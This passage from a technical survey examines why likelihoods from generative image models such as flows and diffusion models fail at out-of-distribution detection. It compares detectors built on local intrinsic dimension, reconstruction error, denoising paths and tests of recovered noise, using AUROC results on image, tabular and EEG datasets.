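In another experiment, Kim and Yoon give the flow pure noise instead of the test picture. A separate pretrained network measures how similar the picture is to the training images, and the noise is stronger for less similar pictures. The flow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 0.994. Kim and Yoon conclude that the ranking by likelihood depends largely on entropy rather than on what a picture shows. However, the similarity score alone reaches 0.995, so the pretrained network detects the out-of-distribution pictures, and the flow's likelihood only reflects the strength of the noise.

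*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) looks for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. The method runs the usual denoising process down to a chosen noise level, then completes it without adding more randomness, which steers the image towards regions of high density. The result is a nearly blank image if the randomness stops at a high noise level, a blurry photograph if it stops at a low level, and a cartoon-like drawing if it stops at a moderate level, even though none of the training sets contained cartoons. On CIFAR-10, each image made this way had a higher likelihood than all 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image.

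Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, those that compressed to smaller files tended to have higher likelihood, with a correlation of 97%. The correlation is probably weaker for ordinary photographs, because these images covered seven levels of blur, up to extreme ones, and blur affects both likelihood and file size.

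These results show that removing detail from a familiar picture is enough to give it an unusually high likelihood, so the effect is not limited to pictures from another dataset. They fit the entropy, geometric and architectural explanations equally well. They also do not show whether the true density of a blurred face is high or zero, because that depends on whether the distribution behind the training photographs includes such pictures.

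### Why tables of data rarely show the paradox

If the paradox depends on high dimension and strong correlations between pixels, it should be rare in ordinary tables of measurements. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested this on all 47 tabular datasets in the ADBench benchmark. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows in each dataset and used its likelihood to separate the remaining normal rows from the anomalies. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it was 0.47. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 on that dataset. The flow's average AUROC over all 47 datasets was 0.86, the highest of any method tested.

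Kim and colleagues count a failure as paradoxical only if most other detectors do better by a clear margin, and no tabular dataset met this condition. This strict definition makes such cases rarer, but they would be rare even if every AUROC below 0.5 counted.

Their first explanation is low dimension, since most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. They prove that when the features are independent and the entropy condition for the paradox holds, a lower bound on the gap in average log-likelihood between normal and anomalous data is proportional to the number of features. With the low-contrast Gaussian noise, detection gets worse as the dimension grows. Scoring by the true density gives an AUROC of about 0.37 in ten dimensions and practically 0 in 3,072.

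To test this on images, Kim and colleagues converted them into approximately independent components and kept only some of the components.

| In-distribution | Foreign | AUROC with 1,024 components | AUROC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Reducing the dimension weakens the paradox but does not remove it, since the first three pairs remain below 0.5 even with 30 components. Dimension alone therefore cannot explain why the paradox is rare in tables with a similar number of columns.

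Their second explanation is that columns in a table are less strongly correlated than pixels. As an indirect measure of correlation, they divide a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features. The ratio is at most 2% for the four image datasets they list, and between 39% and 81% for four of the tables. But nearest-neighbour estimates fall further below the true dimension as it grows, so the ratio would tend to be lower for images even if their pixels were uncorrelated.

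Differences in entropy could also explain the result. Rows that record fraud or faulty measurements may be more scattered than normal rows, in which case the entropy explanation predicts no paradox in any number of dimensions.

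## How well do detectors built on manifold geometry work?

Likelihood alone detects images of house numbers with an AUROC of only about 0.06 when the model is trained on CIFAR-10. Several groups have tried to do better by using the same kinds of model to measure the dimension of the region around an input, the distance between the input and its reconstruction, or the way the input turns into noise.

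### Likelihood plus local dimension

In the earlier example, the needle had a higher density than the sheet but a lower dimension. Kamkari and colleagues base a detector on this difference. It accepts an input only if the log-likelihood and the estimated local intrinsic dimension (LID) each exceed a threshold. If the likelihood is high but the LID is low, the input probably lies on a spike of density that contains almost no probability.

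The relevant local intrinsic dimension (LID) is that of the model's distribution. Estimating it from nearest neighbours would require generated images close to the input, but a model trained on animals and vehicles never generates an image close to a photo of a house number. Kamkari and colleagues therefore compute the LID from the network itself.

For a flow, the LID estimate comes from the matrix of partial derivatives of the map from noise to images. The matrix's singular values measure how much the map stretches noise in each of D perpendicular directions. A flow that turned standard Gaussian noise into the sheet would have singular values of 1, 1 and 0.0001, while one that produced the needle would have 1, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The estimate is the number of singular values above a cut-off τ, so with τ = 0.01 it is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the needle. The cut-off is necessary because an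 invertible map has no singular value of exactly zero.

For a diffusion model, they adapt a method by Stanczuk and colleagues:

1. Add a little noise to the input many times, to get K noisy copies. Stanczuk and colleagues recommend K = 4D.
2. Compute the model's score at each copy. At low noise, the score points back towards the manifold, at right angles to it.
3. Count the independent directions among the K score vectors, ignoring singular values below τ. This estimates how many directions are perpendicular to the manifold.
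4. Subtract this count from D to get the LID.

For a line in three-dimensional space, the scores point in two independent directions, so the LID is 3 − 2 = 1.

No single τ worked on all datasets, so Kamkari and colleagues choose the τ that makes the model's LID estimates at training images match those from local principal component analysis. This method counts the main directions in which an image's nearest neighbours differ from it. The calibration needs no out-of-distribution data. The resulting AUROCs are as follows.

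| In-distribution | Foreign | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.655 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.951 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.864 | 0.959 |

The detector has two thresholds, so these values are not ordinary AUROCs. At each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the pair of thresholds that catches the most foreign inputs, and choosing that pair requires foreign examples. The result cannot be worse than for likelihood alone, since a low enough LID threshold has no effect. Even a useless LID estimate would raise a result below 0.5 to 0.5, because with the likelihood threshold switched off, the LID threshold would reject inputs at random. The fair baseline for the 0.655 on celebrity faces is therefore 0.5, rather than the 0.391 that the flow's likelihood achieves.

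The method assumes that the manifolds of the training data and the out-of-distribution data do not intersect, and that any out-of-distribution data with high likelihood have a lower dimension than the training data. It fails when out-of-distribution images have high likelihood and a local intrinsic dimension (LID) similar to or higher than that of the training images, which may be the case for the faces.

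If the supports are disjoint, the second threshold helps only where the model has wrongly placed density around out-of-distribution data. The method therefore exploits cases where claim (d), that the model has located the support of P, is false.

### Faster estimates of local dimension

Stanczuk and colleagues' method is slow, since 4D is 12,288 score evaluations for a CIFAR-10 picture. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, introduce a faster estimator called FLIPD. As noted earlier, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives a density roughly proportional to σ^(d − D) on a d-dimensional manifold, so the log-density changes by d − D for each unit of log σ. The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density spreads as noise is added, gives this rate of change from the score s_σ:

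LID ≈ D + σ² [ div s_σ(x) + |s_σ(x)|² ].

On a line in three-dimensional space, the score is zero and its divergence is −2/σ², so the formula gives 3 − 2 = 1.

FLIPD takes 0.13 seconds on a CIFAR-10 image, while the older method takes 10.8 seconds. On Stable Diffusion's latent codes, FLIPD takes 0.2 seconds, while the older method needs 2.5 hours to compute the score vectors alone. On synthetic data that mixed manifolds of 10, 30 and 90 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, FLIPD's estimates were off by 1.3 dimensions on average and the older method's by 61.6.

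The estimates are less reliable for photographs because they depend on the type of network. With fully connected networks, FLIPD gives an average of about 130 dimensions for MNIST. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites score-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The nearest-neighbour estimates for MNIST were between 7 and 13. With U-Nets, the convolutional networks normally used in image diffusion models, the automatic procedure for choosing the noise level did not give sensible values.

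FLIPD can still rank images, but its ranking is close to a ranking by compressed file size. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two is 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the older method. A low estimate may therefore mean only that an image is smooth. This weakens the dual-threshold results as evidence for the geometric explanation of the likelihood paradox, because a measure of smoothness would also help detect house numbers.

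The original proof that FLIPD gives the correct dimension covered only flat manifolds. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, extended the theory to curved ones. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, show that with the exact score, the error is at most of order σ². But when the score comes from n samples, the smallest achievable mean squared error in estimating the exact FLIPD value is of order

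1/(n σ^d).

For n samples on a d-dimensional manifold, nσ^d is roughly the number within distance σ of a point. With 50,000 samples, d = 25 and σ equal to half the manifold's width, it is about 0.0015, ignoring constants, so the theory guarantees nothing useful at that scale. Seo and colleagues also assume that the manifold has the same dimension everywhere, and they do not cover trained networks.

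Their theorem applies only to points on the manifold. For a point at distance r from it, the expansion of the noisy log-density given earlier implies a FLIPD value of about d + r²/σ². At r = 10σ, the estimate is 100 too high. An accurate model would therefore give unusually high FLIPD values to out-of-distribution inputs near the manifold, but the dual-threshold rule flags low values.

*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) estimates local intrinsic dimension without computing derivatives. If we add noise to a point on a flat d-dimensional sheet, a network can recover the part of the noise perpendicular to the sheet but not the d components along it. With noise of variance 1 in each direction, the smallest possible squared error in predicting the noise is therefore about d. The paper uses this denoising error as its estimate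 of the dimension, and reports that the method is highly competitive and needs less memory. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) keeps the singular values but uses their ratios instead of their differences, and reports that ratios are more robust.

### Distance between an input and its reconstruction

If an autoencoder's decoder produced exactly the data manifold and its encoder always chose the code whose output is closest to the input, the reconstruction error would be the distance to the manifold. Detection by reconstruction therefore works only if out-of-distribution inputs lie outside the set of images the decoder can produce. This set may be larger than the support of P, so disjoint supports do not guarantee detection.

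In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) tested a plain autoencoder. When trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.67 against celebrity faces but only 0.08 against photographs of towers. When trained on TinyImageNet, it scored 0.15 against faces and 0.21 against bedrooms. In the last three cases, it usually reconstructed the out-of-distribution images better than images from the dataset it was trained on.

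Smoothness can produce this result. Suppose an autoencoder keeps the coarse pattern of a picture and loses the fine detail. If the detail in a frog's skin has a standard deviation of 12 grey levels, and the detail in a tower against a clear sky has one of 4, the frog's reconstruction error is three times as large. A longer code does not necessarily help, since an autoencoder that copied its input would reconstruct every picture perfectly.

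The normalized autoencoder, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this during training. It treats the reconstruction error as an energy, so the model's density is proportional to the exponential of minus the error. Training lowers the error on real images and raises it on images that the model generates, which it reconstructs well. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as the training data, it scored 0.919 against SVHN and 0.887 against CelebA, where the dual threshold scored far lower. The trade-off is that it generates poorer images.

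Osada and colleagues use a flow instead, and state the assumption about supports explicitly: in-distribution images lie on the manifold and foreign ones do not. A flow's reconstruction errors come only from rounding, and Osada and colleagues expect them to grow off the manifold. To increase the errors further, they shift the code z along the line from the origin, by an amount proportional to

( (|z| − √D) / √D )²,

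before mapping it back. This penalty is close to zero for a code at the typical distance √D.

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, adding the typicality penalty to the error raised the average AUROC from 0.949 to 0.963 over 11 foreign sets, which included noise and adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier). On TinyImageNet, the penalty raised the AUROC against faces from 0.47 to 0.96. But the distance of |z| from √D alone gave 0.98 on that pair, so the typicality penalty explains the success there better than distance to the manifold does.

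Osada and colleagues' main tests do not include images of house numbers, which Behrmann and colleagues' Glow model reconstructed as accurately as CIFAR-10 images. A flow's inverse tends to be unstable where its density is low, so a detector that relies on rounding errors may miss foreign images with very high density. Osada and colleagues also exclude foreign inputs that lie on the manifold.

### Reconstruction with diffusion models

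Graham and colleagues (2023) add noise to an image, let a diffusion model remove it, and compare the result with the original. Liu and colleagues (2023) mask part of the image and let the model fill it in. A model trained only on animals and vehicles should fill the masked part of a house number with something that differs from the original.

The amount of noise or masking is hard to choose. With little noise, the picture remains visible, and the network can restore an out-of-distribution image, such as a house number, using the local smoothness that all photographs share. With a lot of noise, the model has to generate most of the picture, so even an in-distribution image comes back changed.

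Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, reran both methods with CIFAR-10 as the training data. Filling in masked parts gave 0.992 against house numbers, but only 0.557 against faces and 0.604 against CIFAR-100, and took about 10,000 network evaluations per image. Graham and colleagues' method gave 0.390 against house numbers, although Kamkari and colleagues had obtained 0.876 with their own version. That version uses a separately pretrained network to compare images, so its result does not depend on the diffusion model alone. Performance therefore depends as much on the details of the model and the comparison as on the principle.

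### The path from image to noise

Heng and colleagues use a single diffusion model for every detection task, even if it was never trained on P. Their method, DiffPath, has four steps:

1. Follow the deterministic path from an image towards noise, in about ten steps.
2. At each step, record the noise ε that the network predicts, which determines how fast the image changes.
3. Also record how much ε differs from one step to the next, as an approximate measure of the path's curvature.
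4. Summarise these values over the whole path, fit a simple density to the summaries of in-distribution images, and flag inputs whose summaries have low density.

The simplest version uses only the total size of the changes in ε. With a model trained on ImageNet, it separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.965. But it could not separate CIFAR-10 pictures from their negatives (AUROC 0.500), because reversing the sign of every value leaves the size unchanged. Zhang and colleagues proved that practically any single score has a blind spot of this kind. Heng and colleagues therefore use six numbers, including some that keep the sign, and these detect the negatives with an AUROC of 0.994.

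DiffPath requires only that the six numbers have different distributions under P and Q. It does not assume that P and Q have disjoint supports or that the model has located the support of P. Training still matters, since a network with random weights averaged 0.501 over 12 pairs, compared with 0.850 for the model trained on ImageNet and 0.931 for one trained on CelebA.

The CelebA model's advantage is partly due to its training data. It separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.897, but it had already been trained on CelebA, the out-of-distribution dataset in that test. Models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet all scored about 0.5 on the same pair.

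*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a method called DISC, which takes many more measurements. At several noise levels, DISC compares the noisy image with the denoised one by pixel error, structural and perceptual similarity, texture, frequency content and the stability of a network's internal values. It then passes all the measurements to an isolation forest, which flags images that are easy to separate from the rest.

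DISC had an average AUROC of 0.826 with CIFAR-10 as the training data and 0.740 with ImageNet. Pixel error alone gave 0.753 on CIFAR-10. The extra measurements also help identify the kind of foreign input. On ImageNet, a small classifier trained on them identified the kind correctly 62% of the time, compared with 34% when trained on the combined scores of ten other detectors. On CIFAR-10, both versions were correct about 71% of the time.

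### Testing the recovered noise

Bomatter and colleagues use two statistics to test the 3,072 noise values that a continuous flow recovers from an image. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far their distribution is from a Gaussian. The other statistic is the standard deviation of the power spectrum divided by its mean, which measures how unevenly power is spread over frequencies. This ratio is 1 for white noise and higher if the values are correlated.

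The two statistics complement each other. For example, sorting Gaussian noise from the lowest value to the highest would not change the Anderson–Darling statistic, but it would move nearly all the power to low frequencies. Bomatter and colleagues convert each statistic to its rank among held-out in-distribution images and use the higher rank as the score. Calibration on in-distribution images controls the false-alarm rate even if the flow is inaccurate, but a less accurate flow will miss more out-of-distribution inputs.

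The method detects atypical noise rather than points outside a support. A perfect flow of this kind would give P the same support as the Gaussian, which is the whole space.

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the detector's AUROC was 0.946 against house numbers and 0.671 against faces. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood. By type of damage, its AUROC was highest for random dots of noise and lowest for reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64).

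The flow also fails to turn large plain backgrounds into Gaussian noise, even in CIFAR-10's own images, so the test wrongly flags some of those images. SVHN's images of house numbers often have plain backgrounds, so this defect may explain part of the result against SVHN.

### How the scores compare

The table lists AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. Kamkari and colleagues measured the values in the first four rows, Heng and colleagues those in the next four, and Bomatter and colleagues those in the last row.

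| Detector | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual threshold, flow | 0.936 | 0.655 | – |
| Dual threshold, diffusion model | 0.944 | 0.648 | – |
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.887 | – |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 0.876 | 0.630 | – |
| Diffusion reconstruction, second test | 0.390 | 0.659 | 0.536 |
| Filling in masked parts | 0.992 | 0.557 | 0.604 |
| DiffPath, trained on ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.580 |
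| DiffPath, trained on CelebA | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 |
| Test of recovered noise | 0.946 | 0.671 | – |

Most of these detectors detect images of house numbers, the standard example of the likelihood paradox, but perform poorly on faces and barely beat chance on CIFAR-100. Small differences between rows mean little, because the research groups used different models and prepared the faces differently. Heng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.995 against faces for a detector that combines several statistics of a flow, while Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.432 for the same method with a different flow.

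Detectors do much better on similar classes when they use pretrained features. Fort and colleagues, for example, reached 0.96 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. On house numbers, the similarity score from Kim and Yoon's pretrained network reached 0.995. However, these features come from large outside datasets, which may already contain pictures like the ones the detector is supposed to flag as foreign.

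The comparison is less one-sided when the classifier has no such advantage or the foreign images are not new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that the Mahalanobis distance scored slightly higher than DISC on CIFAR-10 (0.842 against 0.826), but that DISC scored well above the best classifier-based method on ImageNet (0.740 against 0.653). The foreign sets there included damaged photographs and difficult photographs of known classes, which a classifier may still recognise.

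### Brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) compared the two kinds of detector on recordings of the brain's electrical activity taken with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). One of their datasets contains recordings from more than 2,300 hospital patients, cut into two-second pieces. They trained a classifier to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones and a flow to model the recordings. To create foreign data, they altered the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a hospital. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

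| Change | Maximum softmax probability | Likelihood | Typicality | Test of recovered noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.383 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| About 10% of channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.754 |
| Voltages measured relative to one electrode | 0.517 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.998 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz reduced | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.604 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz reduced | 0.511 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |

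The classifier's confidence was nearly useless for detection, and three other classifier-based scores did little better. Likelihood failed badly when the change smoothed the signal, as it also does on blurred photographs. The recovered-noise test did best throughout, though Bomatter and Gouk helped develop it.

They also measured whether detection prevents wrong diagnoses. Adding an equal number of recordings with a doubled sampling rate lowered the classifier's accuracy from 80.5% to 67.5%. Rejecting inputs with the recovered-noise test restored it to 80.7%, while rejecting those with low classifier confidence raised it only to 69.3%. Using both tests raised it to 84.1%, because the confidence test also rejects ambiguous in-distribution recordings. The combined system classified only 43.7% of the recordings, but half of them had the doubled sampling rate and should have been rejected.

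Bomatter and Gouk suggest that classifier-based detectors look better on image benchmarks because those benchmarks mostly test new classes and their leaderboards often allow training on foreign examples.

The geometry of the training data is known in one of the EEG tests. Each voltage is measured relative to the average of all 19 channels, so the 19 values at any moment sum to zero and the recordings lie in a linear subspace. Measuring the voltages relative to one electrode instead generally moves the recordings out of this subspace. Summing the channels would detect this change almost perfectly. The flow's likelihood scores slightly lower, at 0.950, although the constraint is simple and holds exactly for every training example.

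### Is success on a benchmark evidence for disjoint supports?

By the bound given earlier, the recovered-noise test's score of 0.946 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.67 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the score of 0.992 from filling in masked parts implies at least 0.87. These bounds ignore sampling error and allow the two distributions to share some mass. Even a perfect score would show only that the distributions are mutually singular, which does not imply that their supports are disjoint.

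Poor scores don't show that the supports overlap either. Detectors score from about 0.5 to 0.9 on CelebA, so the low scores must reflect what those detectors fail to measure.

Detectors also succeed on foreign data that may well lie inside the support of P. A slightly brighter photograph of a truck could have been in CIFAR-10, yet the recovered-noise test separates brightened pictures from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.82. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses mirrored CIFAR-10 pictures as one of its foreign sets, although a mirrored truck is as plausible a photograph as the original.

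A detector can also score high because two datasets were resized differently, rather than because of what the pictures show. Heng and colleagues used an ImageNet model that takes pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, so they enlarged CIFAR-10's pictures and shrank the photographs of faces. DiffPath then separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.999. When they first shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

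The manifold hypothesis accounts for this drop. The 12,288 values in an enlarged picture are a linear function of the original 3,072, so before rounding, all the enlarged pictures lie in a subspace of at most 3,072 dimensions. Most of the faces that had only been shrunk lay outside it. The supports may have been disjoint in that test, but only because of how the files had been resized.
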